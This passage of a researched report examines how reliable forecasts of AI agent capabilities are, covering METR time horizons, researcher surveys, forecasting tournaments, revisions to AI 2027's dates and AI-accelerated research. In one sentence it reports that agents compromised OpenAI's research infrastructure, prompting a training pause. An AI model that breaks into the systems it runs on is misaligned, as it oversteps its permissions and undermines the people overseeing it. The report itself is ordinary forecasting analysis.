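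GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had an expenditure horizon of zero, because their apparent gains disappeared when METR measured them again. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. These results depend heavily on what it costs a person to achieve the same gain.

| Cost for a person to gain 1% | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
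| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

When the human cost rises tenfold, Opus 4.8's horizon becomes 120 times as long, so a company using this measure needs a good estimate of what its own staff achieve for the money.

The company also shouldn't spend the whole amount on the agent if a person becomes cheaper partway through. Suppose the first $1,000 spent on the agent brings a 1% gain, which would cost $2,500 with a person, and the next $2,300 brings only another 0.3%, which a person could achieve for $750. The company should stop the agent after $1,000 and pay a person for the rest. METR calls the money saved by switching at the best moment the "cost saving", and considers it a somewhat better measure of an agent's economic value, but harder to estimate.

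The quality of the work also matters. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and rejected some changes as too closely tuned to the contest's exact target. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs, so a company that counts only what it pays for the model could badly underestimate *a* in the delegation formula.

METR measured only agents working alone, and a person working with an agent might do better than either alone. The measure will also stop working if agents no longer fall behind people on large budgets, because the curves for agents and people will never cross.

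### Cheap bets and costly ones

A forecast can justify one decision and be far too uncertain for another. Suppose a company has to decide whether to prepare for an ability that may arrive within a year. If it prepares and the ability doesn't arrive, it loses *E*, the cost of being early. If it doesn't prepare and the ability does arrive, it loses *L*, the cost of being late. Preparing pays when the probability of arrival is greater than

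E / (E + L)

If a prototype costs two weeks of work, and not having one would cost six weeks of sales, the company should build it at any probability above 25%. If dismissing the accounts team too early would cost a year's profit, and doing it too late would cost three months' profit, the company should wait until the probability exceeds 80%. (These figures are illustrative too.)

People who build with agents try to keep *E* small. Ramp let Fable write a large piece of code for its testing system, then ran it alongside the existing code for a few weeks without relying on it. The new code was consistently faster, and if it had failed, Ramp would have lost very little. Anthropic releases almost every new feature of this kind as a "research preview" that it may not support forever, according to a digest of the interview *How Anthropic's product team moves faster than anyone else*. If the next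 model makes the feature unnecessary, Anthropic can withdraw it without breaking a promise.

Hiring is harder to reverse than spending on AI, which a company can cut next month. Cherny recommends giving teams unlimited use of AI and fewer people than they seem to need, according to Lenny's Newsletter's *Head of Claude Code*. Yet even at Anthropic, forecasting what agents will do hasn't made it possible to forecast how many people the company needs. Cherny told Platformer that his team is hiring engineers as fast as it can, even though he thinks the title "software engineer" could start to disappear in 2026. The team prefers generalists, who can move to other work when agents take over part of their job.

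A company that signs a three-year contract for manual bookkeeping is betting that agents won't be able to take over the work soon, while a company that cancels its bookkeeper today is betting that they will. A one-year contract, or a right to cancel after the first year, costs a little more but lets the company wait to see what agents can do before it decides.

A company can reverse changes to a process more easily if it makes them one part at a time. At OpenAI, several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance fell as researchers turned to agents for help, which suggested that they no longer needed the sessions. One team stopped holding them, and it could start them again within a week.

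Teams can also use a forecast's range to time their work. METR's trend suggests that agents will reach a 200-hour time horizon between April and October 2027. A team that needs that ability could have a prototype ready by April and delay irreversible commitments until an agent has passed the team's own tests.

### OpenAI's research intern

AI companies also set dated goals for their own models. In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028 (*OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East). He warned that OpenAI might fail completely, but the company later said it had met the first goal on time.

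A goal differs from a forecast because the company can work toward it by assigning staff and computing power to the project, and a public deadline gives the company a reason to do so. An outsider can therefore treat the goal as information about where the company will put its effort.

OpenAI defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out how much depends on the words "well-defined" and "under human direction". The definition also includes no success rate or cost. A system that completes one in five three-day tasks, with a researcher correcting it along the way, could arguably meet the definition, even though three-day tasks would not be agent-executable.

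Anthropic's forecasts can be just as imprecise. In February, Cherny said that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had correctly predicted that Claude would write 90% of the company's code. In the same answer, Cherny put the share at 70 to 90%, depending on the team, which suggests that the average was below 90%.

Safety problems can also delay a dated goal. In July 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted work on Astra because the model might have critical hacking abilities, and the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by a further 59% in a week. OpenAI's goal survived this, but a product team waiting for one particular model could have faced a delay it could not have predicted from capability trends.

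When a laboratory announces an "intern", the news is mainly a reason for other companies to rerun their private test tasks. If agents now sometimes complete three-day jobs that they never completed before, a company can use that information whether or not "intern" is an accurate name for the system.

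## How have forecasts looking many years ahead fared?

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. By 1985 machines could do very little of that work, and in 2026 an AI agent still can't organise a large wedding. Simon's forecast is easy to grade because he gave a date and an outcome.

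Other well-known failures are harder to judge. Keenable's list of them, *AI predictions that missed their deadlines*, comes with several caveats. Alan Turing made his forecast conditional on how much memory computers would have. Marvin Minsky disputed the magazine quotation still attributed to him. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave only the date he thought most likely. People also collect these predictions because they failed, so a list of them can't show how often long forecasts go wrong.

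### Ninety-five predictions in a spreadsheet

In *How we're predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2015) examined a broader sample of 95 predictions of when AI would arrive, based on methods such as causal models, philosophical arguments and expert authority. The predictions differed considerably and closely resembled older ones that had already failed. The most common answer was that AI was 15 to 25 years away. If people give that answer decade after decade, it is little help in estimating when AI will arrive.

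Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from everyone else's. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* traces this finding to a misread column, and Armstrong and Sotala agree. The public database had no column for who was an expert. The 62 "expert" predictions seem to have been those labelled "expert authority", which apparently meant that the predictor relied on an expert's unexplained intuition, either their own or someone else's. The 33 "non-expert" predictions were the rest. Ray Kurzweil, Rodney Brooks and three others appeared in both groups.

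Armstrong then grouped the predictions by who had made them. One group was researchers who work specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

| Who made the prediction | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
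| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The percentages are rough because each group is small, but the groups seem to differ, with AGI researchers giving early dates most often. This doesn't show that they know more, since someone who thinks AGI is a century away is less likely to make a career of working on it.

### Surveys of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reduced this problem by surveying people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals, regardless of their views on AGI. In autumn 2023, 2,778 of them took part, about four times as many as in the previous survey in 2022.

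Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked 774 the same question about every occupation. Each person gave three dates, each paired with a probability. The researchers fitted a curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves.

| Machines can outperform people in | 10% chance by (2023 survey) | 50% chance by (2023 survey) | 50% chance by (2022 survey) |
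|---|---|---|---|
| every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the expected date for AI to be able to do every task moved only one year earlier, from 2061 to 2060. Between 2022 and 2023, it moved 13 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between those last two surveys, so respondents had a reason to change their minds. But both surveys also asked the same 32 narrower questions about particular tasks, and the expected dates for those moved only one year earlier on average.

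The gap between tasks and occupations is even harder to defend. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation at about the same time. The respondents put the two 69 years apart, and Grace and colleagues found a gap of more than sixty years in all three surveys. They don't know why. One possible reason is that people answering about occupations first had to consider particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and then name one that machines would take over among the last. Thinking about real jobs may make full automation seem further away. (The largest group of answers to that last question was computing and mathematical jobs, which include much of what agents now do best.)

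A smaller change in wording also had a large effect. Half the respondents gave the year by which they expected a 50% chance that AI could do every task, and their combined answer was 17 years away. The others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their combined answers put the 50% point 34 years away. This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year shift between surveys. The shift is still real, because even 34 years is shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

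In one of the survey's longest forecasts, respondents gave a median estimate of 27 years for AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar reward. One of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, was proved with AI in November 2026, three years after the survey. Anyone who planned around the median was wrong by 24 years. But a median of 27 years leaves some probability for three, so a single miss doesn't prove that the whole forecast was unreasonable.

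Grace ran the survey again in 2024, but according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the results were still to come in October 2025.

### The 2022 tournament

Surveys give respondents little reason to research their answers, whereas tournaments reward accuracy. The largest tournament on long-term risks ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had an outcome by mid-2025.

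Three of the AI questions were about scores on MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension). A fourth asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

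| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question, the experts' probability gives a Brier score of 0.84 and the superforecasters' gives 0.95, both worse than the 0.25 they would have got by answering 50%. Both groups were forecasting only about three years ahead.

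The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they didn't simply expect all technology to move slowly. They expected machines to capture 0.32 to 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Over all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did worse than two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The group median was much more accurate than the typical individual, but it didn't beat extending the trend.

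The institute also wanted to learn whose long-range views deserve more trust, so it compared each participant's accuracy on the resolved questions with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. The correlations were close to zero. The test used 38 questions, many of them unrelated to AI, so it could have missed a weak correlation. But at present, a good three-year record is little help in choosing between estimates of the risks by 2100.

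### A panel that expects AGI around 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose short-term forecasts for 2026 were too low, has also forecast when AGI will arrive. The institute defined AGI as a commercial AI system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. In the survey of April and May 2026, the median expert's date was 2050 and the median superforecaster's was 2047. The median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and 75% by 2065.

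These dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. Combining the experts' median answers therefore gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (half of 80%), rising to 50% in the late 2050s and 60% by 2065. Saying that "experts expect AGI in 2050" makes the panel sound more confident than it is. The question also defined AGI's arrival as the date when most panellists would agree that it exists, which could be later than the date when it meets the definition.

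The institute has tracked opinions on a related question, how much AI will affect society by 2040. Panellists answered on a scale that puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Over nine months, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer. These changes were modest, given that the best time horizons grew several times longer over the same period.

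### How the dates of *AI 2027* moved

A small group of forecasters has revised its dates much more often and published its reasons. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described in detail how, during 2027, a fictional company might automate its own programming and research and then build AI far more capable than people. Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, has kept a record of his own forecasts and those of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher.

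Even when they published the scenario in April 2025, 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year for AGI to arrive. Their median, the year by which they gave AGI an even chance of arriving, was later. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2027 and 10% to each of the next eight years. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2030, because the probabilities don't add up to 50% until the end of that year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing.

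Many readers missed this distinction. In January 2026 the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that the team now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s, "as opposed to 2027". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* objects that several newspapers had compared the mode of the old forecast with the output of a new model run with Lifland's settings. Kokotajlo's median had moved by less than three years.

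The table tracks the two men's median forecasts for what they call AGI, meaning AI that can match the best human experts in nearly every kind of mental work.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | The gap between benchmarks and real work; doubts about their own model |
| July–August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 | Errors corrected in the model; evidence that AI had slowed developers down |
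| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in the scenario; first results of a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model, with adjustments |
| April 2026 | about mid-2029 | about mid-2033 | Faster growth in time horizons; Claude Opus 4.6 |
| November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | 35–65% chance before 2028 | METR's study of Anthropic |

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double from 5.5 months to four months. He had also thought that agents would need an 80% horizon of three years before a company could do without human programmers. After seeing Opus 4.6, he lowered that to one year.

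*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) made the dates only slightly earlier. It added two ways to predict when AI will take over coding, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and the other on AI companies' revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that these methods gave nearly the same answer as the older one, based on time horizons, and this made him somewhat more confident.

Less than three months later, METR's 11-week assessment of Anthropic produced a result that was very unlikely under the group's model. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, or about 29 points a year instead of 15. METR guessed that AI's own contribution now accounted for about 80% of the extra speed. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so AI alone would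 be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive one, the probability of a speed-up that large by November was less than 4%.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded by moving their forecasts earlier, back to 2027. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive that year, unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. By their definition, it will have arrived when a company would rather rely entirely on automated researchers than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

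Their simple extrapolations put it between July 2027 and mid-2028, and their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, puts it in February 2027. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use data from Anthropic or assume that METR is right. METR's figure is also uncertain. 凤凰网 reports that under other assumptions about how hard the test questions are, the index rose between 1.1 and 2.9 times as fast as before. If it rose 1.1 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, the speed-up from AI would be only 8%. METR says the 80% is also a guess.

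METR's work moved these forecasts in both directions. In July 2025 Lifland made his date later, partly because AI tools seemed to slow developers down. In November 2026 the whole group made their dates earlier because AI seemed to be speeding up research. Both revisions were reasonable responses to new evidence. But someone who based a ten-year plan on Lifland's median in January would have had to rewrite it before the end of the year, when AGI had still not been built and none of the dates had been tested.

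The shift may also be partly due to a change in the question. Since August, the group has forecast what will happen if AI develops as fast as is technically possible. Before that, its members hadn't agreed on whether to allow for deliberate slowdowns, so the earlier dates aren't strictly comparable with the latest ones.

### Grading the scenario's first year

The scenario also contained forecasts for 2025, which its authors have graded. The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified, the bug-fixing benchmark on which the AI Digest survey was also too optimistic. They expected the best score to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. By the end of the year the record was 80.9%, still below the mid-2025 forecast.

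Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, estimated that progress on the measurable forecasts was at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. In July they raised this to about 75%, and the August update gives 70 to 90%, depending on the measures included and the averaging method. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, ahead of the scenario's $18 billion.

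Such grades depend heavily on the baseline, as time horizons show. METR's 80% horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by a typical run of the forecasters' 2025 model in which AI takes over coding in early 2027. But the graph they originally shared contained an error, and the horizon was growing at only 0.66 times the pace shown there. The forecasters can fairly say that their model was on schedule, but readers who relied on the graph would conclude that progress was about a third slower than forecast.

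The newsletter Second Thoughts objects that the 65% mostly reflects benchmark scores and data-centre construction. How much AI speeds up AI research is closer to the scenario's main argument, and the newsletter points out that, by the authors' own estimate, the actual speed-up had reached only 17% of the prediction. One of the scenario's authors replied that AI companies' revenue, which is also evidence of real usefulness, had since overtaken the forecast. METR's November report gives the authors a better answer, because they calculate from it that AI's contribution to the pace of research is now five months ahead of the scenario.

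### Skill or selection?

Much of Kokotajlo's reputation comes from an earlier essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, which he wrote in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released. In it, he sketched what he expected to happen in each year from 2022 to 2026. *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from the first three years.

| Year described | Right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
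|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Kokotajlo predicted that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and a commenter points to Grok-2's, at about 3 × 10²⁵. He also expected excitement about AI to fade in 2024, but it didn't. The grader found his technical claims more accurate than his social ones, and found him, if anything, too cautious about what AI would be able to do.

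One person graded Kokotajlo's predictions in about an hour, mostly by intuition, and some of the predictions were easy. Still, more than half were right, even though the scenario was meant to show only one way events could go. The share that were right fell from seven out of nine for 2022 to seven out of 16 for 2024, about three years ahead. As a rough comparison, Kokotajlo's predictions received an average of 1.43 points out of 2, while another group's review gave Isaac Asimov's predictions, which looked 36 years ahead on average, 0.82.

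Some technical trends have held for much longer. In the same year as Simon's prediction, Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for a decade, and it roughly did. In 1975 he slowed the forecast to a doubling every two years, and chips stayed close to that for decades. Unlike Simon, who predicted what people would be able to do with such machines, Moore predicted a number that engineers could count and that the industry was working to increase. But we remember Moore's trend partly because it lasted. Processor clock speeds also rose quickly for decades, then levelled off in the mid-2000s.

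Successes like these are hard to interpret if we only look for them afterwards. Suppose 100 people each make ten predictions by tossing a coin. On average, one of them will get at least nine right and look like an excellent forecaster. Nobody knows how many people wrote scenarios about AI in 2021 that are now forgotten.

One remedy is to collect predictions before their outcomes are known. jessicata, a user of the forum LessWrong, does this every year and found that most of the predictions collected about 2025 overestimated AI. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one about eleven months after the deadline, so the forecast counts as wrong, but it was much closer than the researchers' 27 years. jessicata points out that this collection also has a selection problem, because people who make striking predictions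 about the near future tend to expect a lot from AI.

Another remedy is to check how well a forecaster does after becoming known for a success. Kokotajlo has done fairly well over short lead times. Events in 2025 moved more slowly than in *AI 2027* but mostly in the direction it described, and members of his team did well in the AI Digest survey. The success of the 2021 essay is therefore unlikely to have been pure luck.

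Kokotajlo's accuracy about 2022 to 2024 doesn't extend to his dates for AGI, which moved about 40 years earlier in the three years before he wrote the essay. Lifland's history suggests that Kokotajlo's median was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2030 by that November. The first two are rough conversions from the probability he gave for 2040.

### Most long forecasts are still open

The failures of Simon and others are evidence about forecasts made when AI could do very little. Most forecasts from the past decade that look many years ahead can't be scored yet. Open Philanthropy (2023), a grant-making organisation, commissioned 111 questions about AI in 2019, with lead times from six months to more than six years. By June 2023 only 69 had a clear outcome. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, can also be only partly scored. *Situational Awareness a two-year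 scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's eight major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and the other four as open or too early to grade.

Until more long forecasts can be checked against outcomes, the best evidence about their reliability is how much they change and how much they disagree. Forecasters should respond to evidence, so changing a forecast isn't a mistake in itself. A forecast that stays the same can still be wrong. In 2011 Legg expected human-level AI around 2028, and in 2025 he still saw a 50% chance of AGI within three years. It is too early to tell whether he was right in 2011 or has simply not changed his mind.

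Wide disagreement among forecasters who have seen the same evidence is harder to explain away, because they can't all be close to the truth. In 2026 the panel's median expert gave AGI a 25% chance by 2039, while the *AI 2027* authors gave their version of AGI a 35 to 65% chance before 2028. The definitions don't explain the gap, because the authors' is stricter. It requires AI to match top experts, not just the 90th percentile of professionals. The panel answered in spring, before METR's report on Anthropic, but the authors' dates that April were already years earlier than the panel's.

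Some of these forecasts can be checked in 2030, when the next group of questions from the 2022 tournament closes. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

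## Why does reliability fall as forecasts look further ahead?

Distant forecasts are hard to trust in other fields too. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock spent about twenty years collecting predictions about politics and economics from 284 experts. He wrote in *Superforecasting* (2015) that their accuracy had declined towards chance by five years ahead. Accuracy declines faster for some subjects than for others. In 2023 Tetlock and colleagues graded forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about national borders and the spread of nuclear weapons, which both change slowly. The forecasts looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists predicted the spread of nuclear weapons better than generalists did, but they did no better on borders.

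There is little good evidence either way for forecasts that look ten or more years ahead. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), a review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser found it difficult to learn much from past forecasting exercises. Many of the forecasts were too vague to grade, and few came with probabilities. There was rarely a simple rule to compare them with, so a correct forecast might just have been an easy one. Overall, the research makes it likely that accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead, but doesn't show how fast it falls for AI agents. To estimate that, we have to look at the causes, some of which have much better evidence than others.

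### Errors in the growth rate

METR's interval for the doubling time, 2.1 to 4.9 months, already produces a wide range after a year. The table extends the same calculation to 36 months, starting from a horizon of 43 hours and counting 2,000 hours as a working year.

| Doubling time | Growth in 36 months | Horizon in November 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 4.9 months | 160× | 7,000 hours (3½ working years) |
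| 3.6 months | 1,000× | 44,000 hours (22 working years) |
| 2.1 months | 145,000× | 6.2 million hours (3,100 working years) |

After 36 months, the fastest forecast is almost 900 times the slowest, compared with about ten times after one year. This widening follows from arithmetic, so no cause of unreliability is better established. It also affects estimates that look precise. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis, but making it 10% longer would still cut the 36-month forecast almost in half.

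Predicting when the horizon will reach a given length is easier than predicting how long it will be on a given date. At the fastest pace, it reaches one working year in November 2027, and at the slowest, in February 2029. The slowest pace takes 2.3 times as long as the fastest to reach any target. An error that makes the predicted horizon absurd may therefore move the predicted date by only about a year.

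The interval also depends on the assumption that growth is exponential. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) argued in February that METR's data didn't support this. They fitted an S-curve and found that its inflection point, after which growth slows, had already passed. Horizons have since grown to about 43 hours with no sign of slowing, so that fit seems to have been wrong, though METR's tasks have also changed. They also proposed a model that treats base and reasoning abilities separately and puts an inflection point in the near future, which could still be right. An exponential and an S-curve that bends in 2029 give almost the same forecast for next year but very different ones for 2036.

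### Breaks in the trend

The pace can also change after the forecaster has measured it, as it did when companies introduced reasoning models in 2024. If breaks like that came once every two years on average, the chance of at least one would be 22% in the next six months, 39% in the next year and 78% in the next three. (The rate is only an illustration. There have been too few breaks to estimate it.)

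Lasting changes in the pace of progress add more error to long forecasts than temporary ones. If the pace varies randomly around a steady average from year to year, the errors partly cancel, and a three-year forecast misses by about 1.7 times as many doublings as a one-year forecast. If each year's random change is permanent, it misses by about 3.7 times as many, because a change in the first year affects all three.

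There may have been a new break in pretraining loss in 2026. Pretraining is the first phase of training, when a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. As Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that actually came next, averaged over all tokens. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 80% gives 0.22.

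In November, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's loss figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that this gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but that the industry urgently needed shared safety measures. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. If a model typically gave the correct next token a 50% probability, a year of progress would raise that to 51% at the old pace and 58% at the new one.

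Cotra and colleagues note that standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. These laws divide the loss into a floor that no model can get below and a remainder that shrinks as computation grows. If computation grows by the same percentage each year, the remainder shrinks by a constant percentage too, so each year's improvement is smaller than the last. A forecast based on either the old trend or these scaling laws would have missed the acceleration.

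The acceleration may not mean much for what agents can do. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish news site, the factor of seven could be from four to ten, depending on how METR fits the trend. Neither Epoch's capability index nor METR's own index shows a break in its trend at the same time. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long written reasoning. Progress in that skill can raise benchmark scores while the loss barely changes, so benchmark scores and loss can start improving faster at different times.

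There are doubts about the loss data too. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact, and that OpenAI admits its test sample is small. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) gives a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and when it solved the problem, two years of research took effect at once. Anthropic's record, published in response in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), fits this explanation fairly well. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was nearly flat, and that Anthropic's acceleration is less distinct. If OpenAI was catching up, the fast pace may not last.

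The two measures had already diverged in the other direction. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. A forecaster would have missed the effect of reasoning models by following only the loss, and would have seen nothing unusual in early 2026 by following only the index.

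Forecasters who expect a break in the trend can also get the timing wrong. The essay *METR Time Horizons* put the recent doubling time at about 3.5 months and plotted a possible slowdown to seven months by the end of 2026. METR's November estimate was still 3.6 months. We have good evidence that breaks happen but hardly any on how often, and nobody has shown that they can be predicted.

### Tests that run out

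A forecast of a 7,000-hour horizon would be very hard to check. METR's original suite drew on 2,529 hours of work by people. One person attempting a 7,000-hour task would need almost three times as long, and would finish only after the forecast's deadline. METR could use expert estimates, as it already does for many long tasks, but those are less accurate than timings. Kinniment and colleagues state in the title of their November update that capabilities are "getting harder to measure", even though the update concerns tasks of only days or weeks.

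The scale may also stop working if, as Cotra suspects, very long projects are bundles of tasks lasting a few weeks each. The parts of an eight-hour job, such as writing a simple browser game, constantly affect one another. A programmer writing the game's rules may discover that they depend on how the graphics work, so one person can probably finish the job faster than several. A month of work on an online shop is easier to divide, because one person can build the checkout while another builds the inventory page.

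If she is right, an agent's measured horizon could rise sharply once it can reliably do tasks that take a few weeks. Todd says many people expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point.

The evidence for this is suggestive at best. In March, when the best measured horizon was 12 hours, Cotra pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months. But those programs had unusually precise specifications. Cotra also gives a possible exception, a mathematician who struggles with one conjecture for a year. Still, even if the trend continues exactly, a horizon of 3,100 working years may be a poor description of any agent.

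### A target that can be read in several ways

One-year forecasts can refer to an existing test. Forecasts for 2040 usually can't, because nobody knows which tests will exist by then, so they tend to be about concepts like "human-level AI". The predicted date then depends heavily on how the question is worded. When Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers when AI would be able to do all tasks and when it would be able to do all occupations, the combined forecasts were 69 years apart.

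A numerical threshold doesn't always help, because the estimate can be very close to it. In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a great deal, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the same report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

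The dispute extended to an early warning safety threshold that Anthropic had defined in advance. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. If people with access to internal data can disagree about whether models crossed a threshold this summer, they can also disagree about one described in general terms for 2040.

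Vague definitions are a bigger problem for people who expect slow progress, because the same disagreement over a definition shifts their forecasts by more years. If one person's definition requires a time horizon ten times as long as another's, their dates differ by one year when horizons double every 3.6 months, and by more than three years when horizons double every year.

This cause is also partly avoidable, because forecasters can ask about a specific result, such as the proof of a famous conjecture. But a question like that covers only a small part of what most people want to know about AI in 2040.

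### When AI speeds up AI research

AI agents now do part of the work of building the next agents, so they may affect their own rate of improvement, unlike the subjects of most extrapolations. A small error about today's models could then become an error about the pace of research, and so about every later model.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most detailed evidence on how far this has gone. It found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computation, staffing and AI use.

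The main public evidence is the 1.9-fold speed-up on Anthropic's version of the capability index. Its 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, and the figure drops to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would explain the gap. METR is confident that faster growth in training computation didn't cause the speed-up. Its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the extra speed applies only to the present, and other factors probably contributed in late 2025.

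Anthropic said it redacted most of the key evidence to avoid helping other AI developers, and METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions. Mowshowitz points out that the missing material includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and a forecast several years ahead depends on that analysis.

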